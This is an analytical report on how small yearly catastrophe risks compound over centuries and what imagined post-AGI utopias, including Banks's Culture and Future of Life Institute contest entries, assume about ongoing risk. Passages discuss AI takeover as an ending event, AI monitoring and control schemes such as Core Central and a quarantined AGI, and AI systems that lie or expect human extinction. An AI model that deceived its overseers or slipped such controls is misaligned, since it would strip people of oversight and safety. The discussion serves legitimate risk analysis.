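# Cumulative catastrophic risk in imagined post-AGI utopias

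## The question and the concepts it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Novelists, philosophers and the heads of AI companies have written about societies that come after it. A depiction of such a society, whether in an essay, a scenario exercise or a work of fiction, is a *post-AGI world*. Many of these worlds are pleasant, and in some, people have lived in peace for centuries beside machines far more capable than themselves. Machines that powerful would presumably bring some chance each year of a disaster that nobody could undo, and even a small yearly chance adds up over a long enough time. The reader often does not learn why no such disaster has happened.

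The Culture, the setting of a series of science-fiction novels by Iain M. Banks, is a useful example because Banks also wrote about it outside the fiction. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a federation of ships and space habitats about nine thousand years old, with some thirty trillion people, in which AIs cooperate with humans and nobody goes hungry. Banks places the worst danger near the beginning, when the first ships and habitats broke away from the states and companies they had grown out of. He thinks such a breakaway would succeed eventually, because the rebels need to win only once, while the rulers have to win every time. That argument works only if the rebels' victory lasts, unlike the rulers' victories. But anything able to destroy the Culture would also need to succeed only once, so a sceptical reader will want to know why the rebels' victory would last nine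 thousand years.

Becky Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* is set on a moon called Panga. Its factory robots became conscious centuries ago and, according to a Publishers Weekly review (2021), chose to leave rather than live among humans as free citizens. Nobody has seen them since. A reviewer for the Los Angeles Public Library calls this a future "we would be lucky to achieve". It may well depend partly on luck, because it requires centuries in which no robot came back with hostile aims and nobody on Panga built a more dangerous generation of machines.

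Some authors offer their imagined worlds as something to aim for. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says that his earlier and more hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, tried to describe a civilization that had reached adulthood, "where the risks had been addressed". The metaphor places the danger in a civilization's youth but leaves open how much danger remains in adulthood.

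An author who sets a novel five hundred years after AGI has chosen a world that lasted that long, and it may have lasted by luck. This is not a flaw in the story, but it means that the calm in the novel is no evidence that such worlds usually last.

### Ending events, hazard rates and setbacks

An *ending event* permanently destroys the good order in the depiction. Examples are human extinction, takeover by AI, a lasting tyranny and a collapse without recovery. In an interview with Andy Fitch, the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) supplies much of this subject's vocabulary, described two endings that leave people alive. In one, a catastrophe ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever. In the other, a totalitarian regime takes over the world and nobody can ever remove it. The second is also a *lock-in*, an event after which some important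 feature of the long-term future is largely settled. Lock-ins need not be bad, since adopting a free constitution that nobody could ever overthrow would also be one.

Ending events overlap with what philosophers call existential catastrophes. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea of existential risk, defines these as either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or a permanent, drastic loss of its potential. He measures the loss against everything humanity might have achieved, whereas an ending event is a loss relative to the world depicted. A contented society that could never leave its valley might be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's standard even if it never had an ending event.

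The *hazard rate* is the chance of an ending event in a given year, given that none has happened yet. If ten thousand worlds reach their three-hundredth year after AGI without an ending event, and one of them has one during that year, the hazard rate for that year is one in ten thousand. Worlds that had an ending event in year 40 are not counted, and the rate may differ from year to year. The *survival probability* is the chance that no ending event has happened by a given date, and the *cumulative risk* is the chance of at least one over a whole period. The *summed hazard* is the total of the yearly hazard rates. It differs from the cumulative risk and, unlike a probability, can exceed 100 percent.

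Most disasters are not ending events. The philosopher David Thorstad opens *High risk, low reward* (2023) with Derek Parfit's 1984 comparison of a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. The first war would be worse than anything in recorded history, but it would be a setback because humanity could recover, though recovery would take centuries. Even a bloodless coup would be an ending event if nobody could ever reverse it.

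The death toll, like any other snapshot of the damage, is therefore a poor guide to whether a loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes outcomes by biological survival, what civilization can still do, and whether people keep meaningful control over their lives. Even together, these three measures do not show whether a society can recover. Two societies could lose the same share of their people, factories and freedoms, and only one might still have the means to rebuild.

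Suppose that a civilization collapses in a given year with probability *c*, and that a collapsed civilization never recovers with probability *u*. Collapse then adds *c* × *u* to the hazard rate. If *c* is one in 1,000 and *u* is one in 100, both invented figures, collapse adds one in 100,000. Using the probability of collapse itself would overstate that contribution a hundredfold.

Estimates for the real world are easy to confuse in this way. Thorstad cites three for the period up to 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50 percent chance of civilizational collapse, participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median of 19 percent for human extinction, and Ord gave one in six for existential catastrophe. Rees's figure is the highest, as one would expect if some collapses are temporary. But the people asked also disagreed about the risks themselves, since Ord's figure for existential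 catastrophe, which includes extinction, is slightly lower than the conference's median for extinction alone.

Setbacks still raise the hazard rate, since a society in trouble is more vulnerable to further shocks. Ord uses the term "risk factor" for conditions that may not ruin humanity's future by themselves but raise the chance that something else will. His example is war between great powers, and he told Fitch that ruling it out would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century.

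### State risk and transition risk

Risk can come from being in a certain condition or from getting into it. A *state risk* lasts as long as the condition does, so the total risk grows with time. The standard example is an asteroid strike: unless somebody can deflect asteroids, the chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. A *transition risk*, also called a "step risk", occurs once, during the change from one condition to another. Switching on the first AGI is an example, if the danger lies in whether its builders gave it the right goals. According to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the distinction seems to come from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and AI is perhaps the clearest case of a transition risk.

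If that classification is right and complete, little risk from AI remains three centuries after AGI, and the world's long peace needs no special explanation as far as AI is concerned. But if part of the danger is a state risk, the world faces that part again every year.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy holds a strong form of the second view. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI risk into their premises, sets out his reasoning from a podcast interview. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that because AI systems keep learning and eventually modify themselves, guaranteeing safety would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and formal verification (proving mathematically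 that a program behaves as specified) can approach certainty but not reach it. An existential failure also allows no second attempt, unlike an ordinary security breach.

Yampolskiy's argument against guarantees is persuasive, but it gives much less reason to think that the hazard rate is high. Most software bugs do not destroy anything, so the argument needs a further premise about how often a flaw in an advanced AI would go uncorrected until it caused an ending event. His premises about bugs are all consistent with a rate of one in a billion per year. If the premises hold, they do establish that AI danger has a state component, which a depiction leaves out if it treats AGI as a danger already past.

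By contrast, most of the danger lies in transitions according to the forum entry, because human-made risks account for most of the total and tend to be transition risks. Natural risks tend to be state risks. The entry's conclusion is shaky for any society that keeps what it has invented. Nuclear weapons are human-made, but the arsenals carry a risk every year they stand ready, and that risk does not reliably shrink over time. In *The Precipice revisited*, a lecture updating his book, Ord (2024) judged that the danger of nuclear war had grown since Russia invaded Ukraine, even as the risk from climate change was falling.

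### Existential security

Ord calls a lasting escape from such dangers *existential security*, which he describes in *The Precipice* as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". To get there, he argues, humanity has to get clear of the risks it faces now and set up safeguards that protect its future for good. He compares the first task to fighting the latest fire and the second to making sure that fire never again poses a serious threat.

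Ord calls zero risk an impossible target and thinks that pursuing it might do harm. He asks humanity to bring this century's risk down to a very low level and then keep lowering it each century, so that the total over the whole future stays small. He thinks of that total as a budget that all generations share and none can add to. The risk has to keep falling because it compounds. If it stays constant at any level above zero, a society that lasts long enough will almost surely suffer a catastrophe. The risk can rise in an occasional century as long as the trend is downward.

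That may be less demanding than it sounds. Ord points out that some work, such as building institutions to manage risk, lowers the risk in many centuries at once. New dangers may also stop appearing as civilization approaches *technological maturity*, the point at which it has developed nearly every technology it can.

Ord's shorter version of the goal, that humanity should avoid failing immediately and "make it impossible to fail", overstates the idea. On his own account, some risk may remain in every century, so humanity can hope only for good odds of avoiding failure across all of them. The slogan would also be a bad test for imagined worlds. Taken literally, it would require every author to prove perfect safety, which an author could do only by inventing a guardian that never makes mistakes.

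A level rate can also be enough if the future has an end, such as when the last stars burn out, and the rate is tiny relative to the time remaining. Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, suggested to Ord that the yearly probability has to either become really low or keep declining. If a novel or essay covers only a thousand years, its society needs a low rate only for that long, which is a milder condition than Ord's because he is considering the entire future.

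### The time of perils

The *time of perils* hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level, and stay there, if humanity survives the next few centuries. It comes mainly from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who supplied the name, and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord.

Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* (2019) traces the earlier part of this history. Sagan wrote in 1994 that ours is the first species on Earth able to destroy itself and the first able to secure its future by spreading to other planets. John Leslie expected about a century and a half of grave danger, followed by an excellent chance of surviving for many more millennia. Parfit wrote in 2011 of "the hinge of history" and thought that descendants who got past it could spread through the galaxy. In the interview with Fitch, Ord compares this period to a narrow ledge between a cliff and a drop,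 and he believes that humanity will never face a more dangerous one.

Parfit, Sagan and Ord give different reasons for expecting safety afterwards. Parfit relies on dispersal. Sagan mentions it too, but in the passage Thorstad quotes, the civilizations that survive are those that set limits on what anyone may do. Ord thinks human power has outgrown human wisdom, and he looks to new institutions to close the gap.

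An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum defines the time of perils hypothesis as the view that we now live in a period of unusually high risk. Thorstad's definition adds that the risk will later drop. This difference matters for utopias because a world set centuries after AGI depends entirely on the drop. Thorstad considers that part of the hypothesis poorly supported, while others expect wealth and mature technology to lower the risk.

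Amodei's image of adolescence and adulthood also goes back to Sagan. His essay begins with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer says that if she could ask an alien civilization only one question, she would ask how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei wishes he had the aliens' answer. Anyone who writes about a flourishing society long after AGI can supply an invented one.

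This report asks whether each depiction assumes a hazard rate close to zero and whether it shows what would produce such a rate. A novel can be consistent without doing either, because it may follow a world that was lucky. An author who calls a world stable, or recommends it as a destination, has less freedom, because a claim of stability implies a low hazard rate even if the author never mentions it.

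Naming a safeguard only begins to answer the second question. The safeguard has to work every year, against each kind of ending event, without causing such events itself. Adding more safeguards helps only if they do not all fail together. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when a single fault defeats several protections that people had assumed were independent. A society whose police, courts and early-warning network all ran on copies of one AI system would be vulnerable to such a failure.

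## How small annual risks add up over centuries

A post-AGI world with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year has a 99 percent chance of getting through its first year. Its chance of getting through two years is 99 percent of 99 percent, or about 98 percent, and each further year multiplies the figure by 0.99 again. With r for the yearly hazard rate and T for the number of years, the survival probability S at a constant rate is

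S = (1 − r)^T

For three rates, each a tenth of the one above it, the formula gives these survival probabilities:

| Hazard rate | 100 years | 500 years | 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% a year | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% a year | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.01% a year | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If the risk of a civilization-ending catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of one within an eighty-year life is under 8 percent, so people might reasonably feel safe. But their civilization has only a 61 percent chance of lasting 500 years, and it will more likely than not end within 1,000 years.

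Some figures appear twice in the table because survival depends almost entirely on the rate multiplied by the time. A rate of 1 percent over 100 years and a rate of 0.1 percent over 1,000 years both give a summed hazard of 1 and a 37 percent chance of survival. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) gives the general rule, which also covers rates that change over time. If H is the summed hazard up to some date, the probability of surviving to that date is e^(−H), where e is about 2.718. For small yearly rates, the two formulas agree closely. A summed hazard of 0.1 leaves a 90 percent chance of survival, and one of 5 leaves less than 1 percent.

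The cumulative risk is always smaller than the sum of the annual risks, because a world can end only once. At 0.1 percent a year for 1,000 years, the annual risks add up to 100 percent, but the cumulative risk is 63 percent.

To make a world likely to last, an author can choose a survival probability S over T years and solve for the highest constant annual risk that allows it, r = 1 − S^(1/T). The table gives r for 500 years, 1,000 years, and the 9,000 years of Banks's Culture.

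| Chance of lasting | 500 years | 1,000 years | 9,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 in 720 a year | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 85,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 900,000 |

To last twice as long with the same chance of avoiding catastrophe, a world must halve its annual rate of catastrophic risk. Raising that chance from 90 to 99 percent over the same period requires a larger reduction, to about a tenth of the original rate.

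### Several dangers and uneven years

These limits apply to the total rate from every kind of ending event. A world has to survive all of its dangers every year, so their rates add. The addition is exact if we count each ending event only under the danger that struck first. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses the simplest version, dividing each century's total risk, r, into a biological part, b, and a part for everything else, n, so that r = b + n.

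Suppose a world faces five dangers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it in any given year. Any one alone would leave a 95 percent chance of lasting 500 years. Together they amount to about 1 in 2,000 a year, and the chance drops to 78 percent. To raise it to 90 percent, the world would need to keep each danger below about 1 in 24,000 a year. Risks from separate settlements add up in the same way if an accident in one could destroy all the others.

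An author who invents a cure for one danger still leaves the society exposed to the others. If the annual risk is 1 in 1,000 from rogue AI and 1 in 10,000 from engineered disease, abolishing disease lowers the total by only an eleventh. Thorstad calls the risk from other sources "background risk" and shows that it also reduces the benefit of the cure, because people saved from one catastrophe may soon die in another. He considers a permanent cut in biological risk of 1 percent of its level, over a future of up to a million years. The expected number of extra years of human life is roughly proportional to b/r², where b is the biological risk per century and r is the total risk per century. With the same biological risk, the cut therefore adds about 400 times fewer expected years when total risk is 20 percent a century than when it is 1 percent.

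Real rates would also vary from year to year. The order of good and bad years does not affect the chance of reaching the end, but a single bad year can use up much of the risk that a long period allows. For a 90 percent chance of lasting 500 years, the annual hazards can add up to about 0.105. If one crisis, such as a failed coup by the managers of the AI system, carries a 5 percent chance of an ending event, it uses nearly half of that total, and the other 499 years then need an average rate of 1 in 9,200 instead of 1 in 4,700. Thorstad gives a more extreme case, in which a society wants its average risk to be one in a million per century but one generation runs a risk of one in ten. About a hundred thousand later generations would then have to run no risk to bring the average back down.

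### The condition for lasting forever

Ord's existential security concerns the whole future rather than survival to a fixed date. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that a civilization has some chance of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making only if its hazard, summed over all future time, is finite. They call this total "cumulative risk", a term that elsewhere usually means the probability of at least one catastrophe. If the total is H, the chance of lasting forever is e^(−H), which falls to zero as H grows without limit.

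"Forever" needs a qualification because Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out natural catastrophes, which would eventually destroy a civilization that had escaped all the others. They cite an estimate that the natural rate of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year.

A hazard rate can keep falling toward zero and still fall too slowly to leave any chance of surviving forever. Suppose the hazard rate per century is c/(1+t), where t is the number of centuries since AGI. The rate starts at c, then falls to half of c after one century and a tenth of c after nine. The summed hazard up to t is c × ln(1+t), where ln is the natural logarithm, so the probability of surviving to t is (1+t)^(−c). The summed hazard grows very slowly but has no upper limit, because it rises by about 0.69c each time 1+t doubles. The survival probability therefore falls toward zero as t increases, and the chance of lasting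 forever is zero.

If the rate falls as c/(1+t)², with t in centuries, it is a quarter of its starting value after one century and a hundredth after nine. The total hazard up to time t is c × t/(1+t), which approaches c but never exceeds it. The chance of lasting forever is therefore e^(−c).

With c set at 0.1 per century, all three worlds below begin with a rate of about 0.1 percent a year.

| Hazard rate per century | 500 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
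| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant at 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 0.005% | effectively 0 | 0 |
| 0.1/(1+t) | 84% | 79% | 63% | 40% | 0 |
| 0.1/(1+t)² | 92% | 91% | 91% | 90% | 90% |

The world with the slower decline does not meet the condition, but it has a 79 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and a better than even chance of lasting 100,000. The condition is therefore much too strict for a novel set five centuries after AGI, but it matters for authors who promise that the good order will never end.

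The accumulation of small risks matters most for static utopias, where people have solved their problems and little changes from one century to the next. If the hazard rate in such a world is constant and above zero, the summed hazard grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain to end that world eventually. The same is true if the rate falls for three hundred years and then settles at one in a million a year.

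Trammell and Aschenbrenner model how risk accumulates when technology stops advancing. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and no level is perfectly safe. A society that stops advancing therefore keeps its current hazard rate permanently and cannot survive forever, even if it might have survived by continuing to advance. To illustrate, they imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the following century again. If the century were repeated enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

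This argument against static utopias is weaker than it may look. A world with a constant risk of 1 in 10 million a year would last 10 million years on average, and its inhabitants could fairly call it stable. A society could also stop developing technology and go on getting safer by other means, such as better inspection or wiser law. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second example allows for this by multiplying a technology term, which grows as (1+t)^k, by a safety term that shrinks as (1+t)^(−2) whatever happens to technology. The summed hazard is finite if k is below 1 and infinite if k is above 1, so rapid growth makes permanent survival impossible. If technology stands still, k is zero, which gives the fast decline in the table, and the society may last forever. A society is therefore doomed in the long run if its technology and safety both stand still, or if its dangers grow too quickly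 for its safeguards.

Neither example gives a reason to expect the rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner look for such a reason in another model, in which richer societies choose to spend more on safety.

### When nobody knows the rate

All of these calculations treat the hazard rate as known, but nobody knows what it would be after AGI. Suppose someone thinks a new post-AGI world is equally likely to be risky, with a constant hazard rate of 1 percent a year, or safe, with a constant rate of 0.001 percent a year.

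The overall chance of lasting 500 years is about 50 percent. This is the average of the survival probabilities for the two kinds of world in the example, which are 0.7 percent for the risky kind and 99.5 percent for the safe kind. Averaging the two annual rates first, which gives about 0.5 percent, and putting that into the formula produces 8 percent. That result is wrong because no world in the example has a rate of 0.5 percent.

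| Years since AGI | Chance of lasting this long | Chance that a surviving world is the safe kind | Estimated yearly rate for a surviving world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100 | 68% | 73% | 1 in 370 |
| 500 | 50% | 99.3% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 99.996% | 1 in 96,000 |

The last column falls by a factor of nearly 500 because the risky worlds drop out, leaving almost only safe ones. No world in the example ever becomes safer. Ord describes the same process and stresses that the observer gains evidence about how robust the object was all along, while the object itself need not become more robust as it ages. He shows that this can happen even when the true rate rises over time, as long as it rises slowly enough and nobody knew at the outset how large it was.

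On these assumptions, people in a 500-year-old utopia can therefore be fairly confident that their world is safe. Its founders had no such assurance, and at the founding its chance of lasting 500 years was one in two. When an author recommends such a world to present-day readers, those readers are in the founders' position.

The economist Martin Weitzman had found the same mathematics in a different problem. Governments compare costs today with benefits in the distant future by applying a discount rate, and at any steady rate, compounding reduces benefits a few centuries away to almost nothing. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued that when the right rate is uncertain, governments should average the discount factors (the present values of a future dollar under each possible rate) instead of the rates.

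If annual discount rates of 1 percent and 4 percent are equally likely, for instance, a dollar 400 years away is worth about 1.8 cents today at the lower rate and practically nothing at the higher one. The average is about 0.9 cents, which is the value a single rate of 1.2 percent would give. That rate is much closer to 1 percent than to the midpoint of 2.5 percent. For more distant dates, the effective rate falls toward the lowest rate considered possible. Freeman, Groom and Pizer trace the theory of declining discount rates, which the UK and France have adopted, to this result.

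Replacing the interest rate with the hazard rate, and the discount factor with the survival probability, turns Weitzman's problem into the one about survival. Ord calls the mathematics identical. The conclusion may be more secure for survival than for money. Economists have argued over whether to average present values, as Weitzman did, because averaging future values gives the opposite result. Survival doesn't involve this choice, because the chance that an uncertain world lasts is the average of the chances for each kind of world it might be, weighted by how likely each kind is.

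How strongly long survival suggests a very low rate depends heavily on what people believed at the start. The inference is so strong in the example above because only two rates are possible, and one is a thousand times the other. If every constant rate between zero and 1 percent a year had seemed equally likely instead, then by Ord's formulas a world that has lasted 500 years would still have an estimated rate of about 1 in 500 a year, and an even chance of lasting about another 500 years. The estimated rate after t years is close to 1/t, so it would take around 100,000 years of survival to bring the estimate down to 1 in 100,000 a year. A utopia's long history is thus fairly weak evidence of great safety unless people have independent reason to think that very low rates are achievable.

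Under the evenly spread beliefs just described, a static world's probability of survival still falls toward zero, but much more slowly than it would at a known rate. If people are sure that the rate is above some minimum, however small, the decline eventually becomes exponential again. A civilization has a chance of lasting forever only if there is some probability that its hazard, summed over all time, is finite.

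### Thorstad's warning and Shulman's reply

The first "mistake" Thorstad describes is to discuss cumulative risk when the risk per period would be more informative. He criticizes a calculation by Bostrom, who imagines a billion people living on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, or about 10^16 future lives. Lowering the chance of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then save, in expectation, a hundred million lives. The reduction sounds trivial, so protecting the future seems to do a great deal of good for very little effort.

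Thorstad replies that this change is not trivial, because Bostrom needs it to be a change in the chance of surviving the entire billion years, or ten million centuries. For that chance to be even one in a hundred million, a constant risk could be no higher than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6). Ord's estimate of one in six for this century is about a hundred thousand times higher. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, a blog version of the argument, Thorstad calls Bostrom's estimate "worse than false: it is badly misleading". He adds that people alive today can influence risk in their own century and perhaps the next few, but have little power over risk a million centuries from now.

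The same confusion can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate a utopia's safety. A 99 percent chance of lasting 500 years sounds modest for a good society, but it requires an annual risk of disaster of about 1 in 50,000. An annual risk of 1 in 1,000 sounds very low, but it makes disaster more likely than not over a thousand years. Anyone who calls a world safe should state how likely it is to avoid disaster and over what period.

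The best-known objection to such calculations predates Thorstad's paper. It is the researcher Carl Shulman's comment on Michael Dickens's *Should We Prioritize Long-Term Existential Risk?* (2020). Dickens had argued that reducing risk becomes more valuable as risk gets lower. At a 50 percent risk of extinction per century, humanity would last two centuries on average, and at 25 percent it would last four. Shulman replied that at 50 percent per century, the chance of surviving a million years, a typical span for a mammalian species, is around 10^(−3000). At 25 percent it is about 10^(−1250). He called this "completely absurd" and, citing Weitzman, blamed the assumption that the hazard rate is constant and known with certainty. Over long periods, scenarios with high rates contribute almost nothing, so the answer depends on the plausible scenarios in which risk becomes low and stays low.

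Shulman instead started from the estimates in Ord's *The Precipice*, a one-in-six risk of extinction this century and another one-in-six risk across all later centuries. If the two are independent, humanity has about a 69 percent chance of lasting as long as is physically feasible. Dickens answered that his 50 percent was only an illustration and that his thesis did not need a constant rate. He proposed a 10 percent risk this century and a 90 percent risk over the rest of the future, which leaves a 9 percent chance of lasting that long, though he did not think this scenario very likely.

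Shulman is right that nobody should be certain the rate of risk is constant. But the tiny probability of long-term survival is not absurd in itself, because a society that did face a 50 percent risk every century would have exactly that chance. The long survival of other mammals is little reassurance, since none of them built weapons or AI.

Other writers have since made the objection to Thorstad directly. Rendall (2024), in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, starts from the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving another 10,000 years. Rendall finds the implied risk for the coming century plausible, if depressing, but thinks the long-run odds are far too pessimistic, partly because other estimates are lower. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought Stern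 had exaggerated the rate at least tenfold, and giving equal weight to 0.1 and 0.01 percent raises the chance of surviving 10,000 years to about 18 percent.

A smoother spread of beliefs has a similar effect. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result from Sozou's work on why people and animals discount delayed rewards. If beliefs about a constant hazard rate follow a particular distribution with mean k, the probability of surviving T years is exactly 1/(1 + kT). With a mean of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is 1 in 11.

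Rendall also argues that some dangers may not exist. He quotes the economist Talbot Page, who said that in such cases "there is only one 'trial.'" Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a certain kind of AI accident is impossible, and a 10 percent chance that it has a 1 percent risk of happening each year. The estimated risk in the first year is 0.1 percent, the same as Stern's figure. Yet the chance of getting through 1,000 years without an accident is 90 percent, compared with 37 percent if the annual risk really were 0.1 percent. Two experts who agree on next year's risk could therefore disagree widely about the next millennium. An estimate for a single year is a poor basis for judging a utopia unless it comes with an account of where the uncertainty lies.

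The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, accepts that small risks compound, but thinks people should assign a non-trivial probability to reaching a state where the risk is close to zero. Even if there is only a 10 percent chance that such a state is possible, and a 10 percent chance of surviving long enough to reach it, the future's expected size falls by a factor of only a hundred. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad calls this move "the nontrivial probability gambit" and complains that his critics assign such probabilities to claims he has challenged without offering substantial new arguments for those claims.

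Both sides accept the compounding formula and agree that a very long future requires a very low annual risk. The time of perils hypothesis holds that risk would drop to such a level. *Three mistakes* mostly sets this hypothesis aside, and Thorstad acknowledges there that it would change his conclusions. The two sides still disagree about how likely the drop is, which arithmetic cannot settle.

The critics' reply is much more useful for estimating the value of the future than for showing that a utopia is stable. Thorstad calculates that a constant risk of 1 percent per century would cut Bostrom's 10^16 future lives to an expected 10^11. A 1 in 100 chance of escaping into near-perfect safety, as in the blogger's example, would raise the expected number to about 10^14, a thousand times more. That is a large difference for someone deciding whether to spend money on preventing extinction, but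 99 out of 100 such worlds would still fail. If a world would soon collapse without the safeguards that would make it safe, and its author gives those safeguards a 10 percent probability, its chance of lasting is also about 10 percent.

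## What published post-AGI worlds assume about continuing risk

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies, held a contest for hopeful pictures of life after AGI. According to the institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams from 44 countries competed for up to $100,000. Each team described the year 2045, at least five years after AGI arrived, and supplied a timeline of events from 2022 to then. Entries also had to include two short stories about daily life, answers to a set of questions, and a piece of art, music or video.

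The organisers fixed the outcome in advance. Under the ground rules, the United States, the EU and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, the world was not dystopian, and there had been "no major wars or other global catastrophes". Entrants could include scares and near misses in their timelines, but not a global catastrophe. The 144 timelines that reach 2045 safely are therefore no evidence that the world is likely to do so, because the rules required that ending however unlikely everyone involved thought it was.

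The organisers were open about this assumption. They said that "worldbuilding is not prediction" and let contestants choose improbable futures, provided they were believable and consistent. They also asked entrants to explain how the world had averted major wars, climate disaster and the risks from advanced AI, according to the introduction to *Imagine A World*, the Future of Life Institute's later podcast series about the winners.

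*Team Harmonic AGI's Answers*, one of the entries, reproduces a question asking how the world had ensured that AGI "has at least so far remained safe and controlled". Because the question asks only about AGI "so far", an entrant could answer it in full by describing how people got past the danger, without explaining what would prevent it in 2046. The team's answer begins with Unity Logic, an imaginary algorithm of 2022 that turns AI development away from speed and money and towards harmony. Such an invention might deal with a transition risk, but it would take a further argument to show that it would keep working for centuries.

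### Four prize-winning worlds

The first prize went to *To Light*, by Mako Yass, a writer and game designer in Auckland. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* series, Yass says he assumed that AI systems will at some point abruptly begin to set their own strategies, and that people will get no second chance if they have made a mistake. The researchers in his story prepare by learning to decode how an AI stores its knowledge, which lets them question it without its knowing. The interviewer, Guillaume Riesen, gives the example of a team that finds its new AI expects humans to be extinct within fifty years of its release. Such findings frighten governments into forming a worldwide alliance, which builds a safe AGI.

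In the world Yass imagines, by 2045 a pill cures most diseases, people can move their minds into a sturdier form, and wealth is almost equal. Danger has practically disappeared. Yass says the biggest problem left is that some people refuse the pill and so go on ageing and dying. The AI has handed control back to humanity, and the two have more or less merged. The only world-ending event that seems to worry anyone is the shutdown of a simulation. Some inhabitants suspect that they live in one and that its makers will switch it off once humanity has found peace, and Yass jokes that they were right because he stopped writing.

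*To Light* gives a careful account of a transition risk but assumes almost no state risk. The tests take place before an AI is released and reveal what it expects at that point. The outcome after that depends on humanity and the AI continuing to want the same things, even while people redesign their own minds. Yass also acknowledges that the tests may not work. He worries about systems built on large language models, which "know how to lie before they know how to care what the truth is". The most capable AI systems of 2026 are built this way.

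*Core Central*, which shared second prize, describes more trouble, and a safeguard meant to work every year. Seven University of Cambridge researchers wrote it. Speaking for the team, John Burden and Henry Shevlin told the Future of Life Institute that early scares with runaway AI in this imagined world prompted more research into control. Its timeline also includes international standoffs over autonomous weapons. By 2043, every government relies on a network of AI systems, or "cores", under one coordinating system called Core Central.

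A United Nations agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, watches for cores that drift from their purpose. If a core devoted to education took up gardening instead, the gardening would be harmless, but Burden and Shevlin point out that nobody could be sure the core would not drift further, to murder. They think Core Central would treat such a core like a cancer and remove it.

The arrangement is weakest if Core Central itself goes wrong. According to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a summary by the Cambridge centre where most of the team worked, an AI system created the agency. Some of its inspectors are "Avatars", AIs with humanlike personalities that constantly exchange information with the cores and take instructions from them. A fault in Core Central would probably affect those inspectors too, which would be a common-cause failure. That would leave only the human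 inspectors to check a mind that the team describes as incomprehensibly alien.

Burden and Shevlin acknowledge that the agency can preserve good values in the system but cannot put them there, and they mention the danger of totalitarianism. They still prefer one AGI to several, because two powerful systems with slightly different aims might fight and harm humanity in the process. Their world has a lower risk of war between AIs but no rival system to fall back on if the single AGI fails. That may be a good trade, but it depends on how often a single system fails, and they give no figure for this.

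The other second prize went to *Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley. In *Imagine A World* (2023), the series' presenters introduce it by asking whether governments would take new technologies seriously before something like an AI-driven war. In the story they do not, even though prediction markets (in which people bet on the results of a policy) and AI research assistants have made them wiser. In 2038 the American and Chinese military AIs react to each other's manoeuvres until both countries believe they are being invaded. Diplomats stop the crisis within about a day. Two years later the powers sign the Delhi Accords, merge their leading AI projects and restrict everyone else's.

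The Accords are meant to be temporary. In 2045 the most advanced systems are still inside secure laboratories, and researchers are working out how to build a superintelligence safely. This world has AGI, but its timeline ends before the transition that most worries its inhabitants.

*Hall of Mirrors*, which took third prize, has the same feature in a more alarming form. Most of its technology consists of narrower AI tools, and its one true AGI, Siren, makes music under heavy quarantine. Michael Vassar, the main author, told the Future of Life Institute that giving Siren more than a tiny influence would mean letting the world end almost immediately. He calls the world "very, very unstable" simply because Siren exists, and says that sooner or later its people will need something more permanent than keeping Siren's interests narrow. Vassar therefore accepts that his world carries a state risk,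 and he says more plainly than the other three winners discussed here that the danger has not passed.

### Essays and scenarios about the next decade

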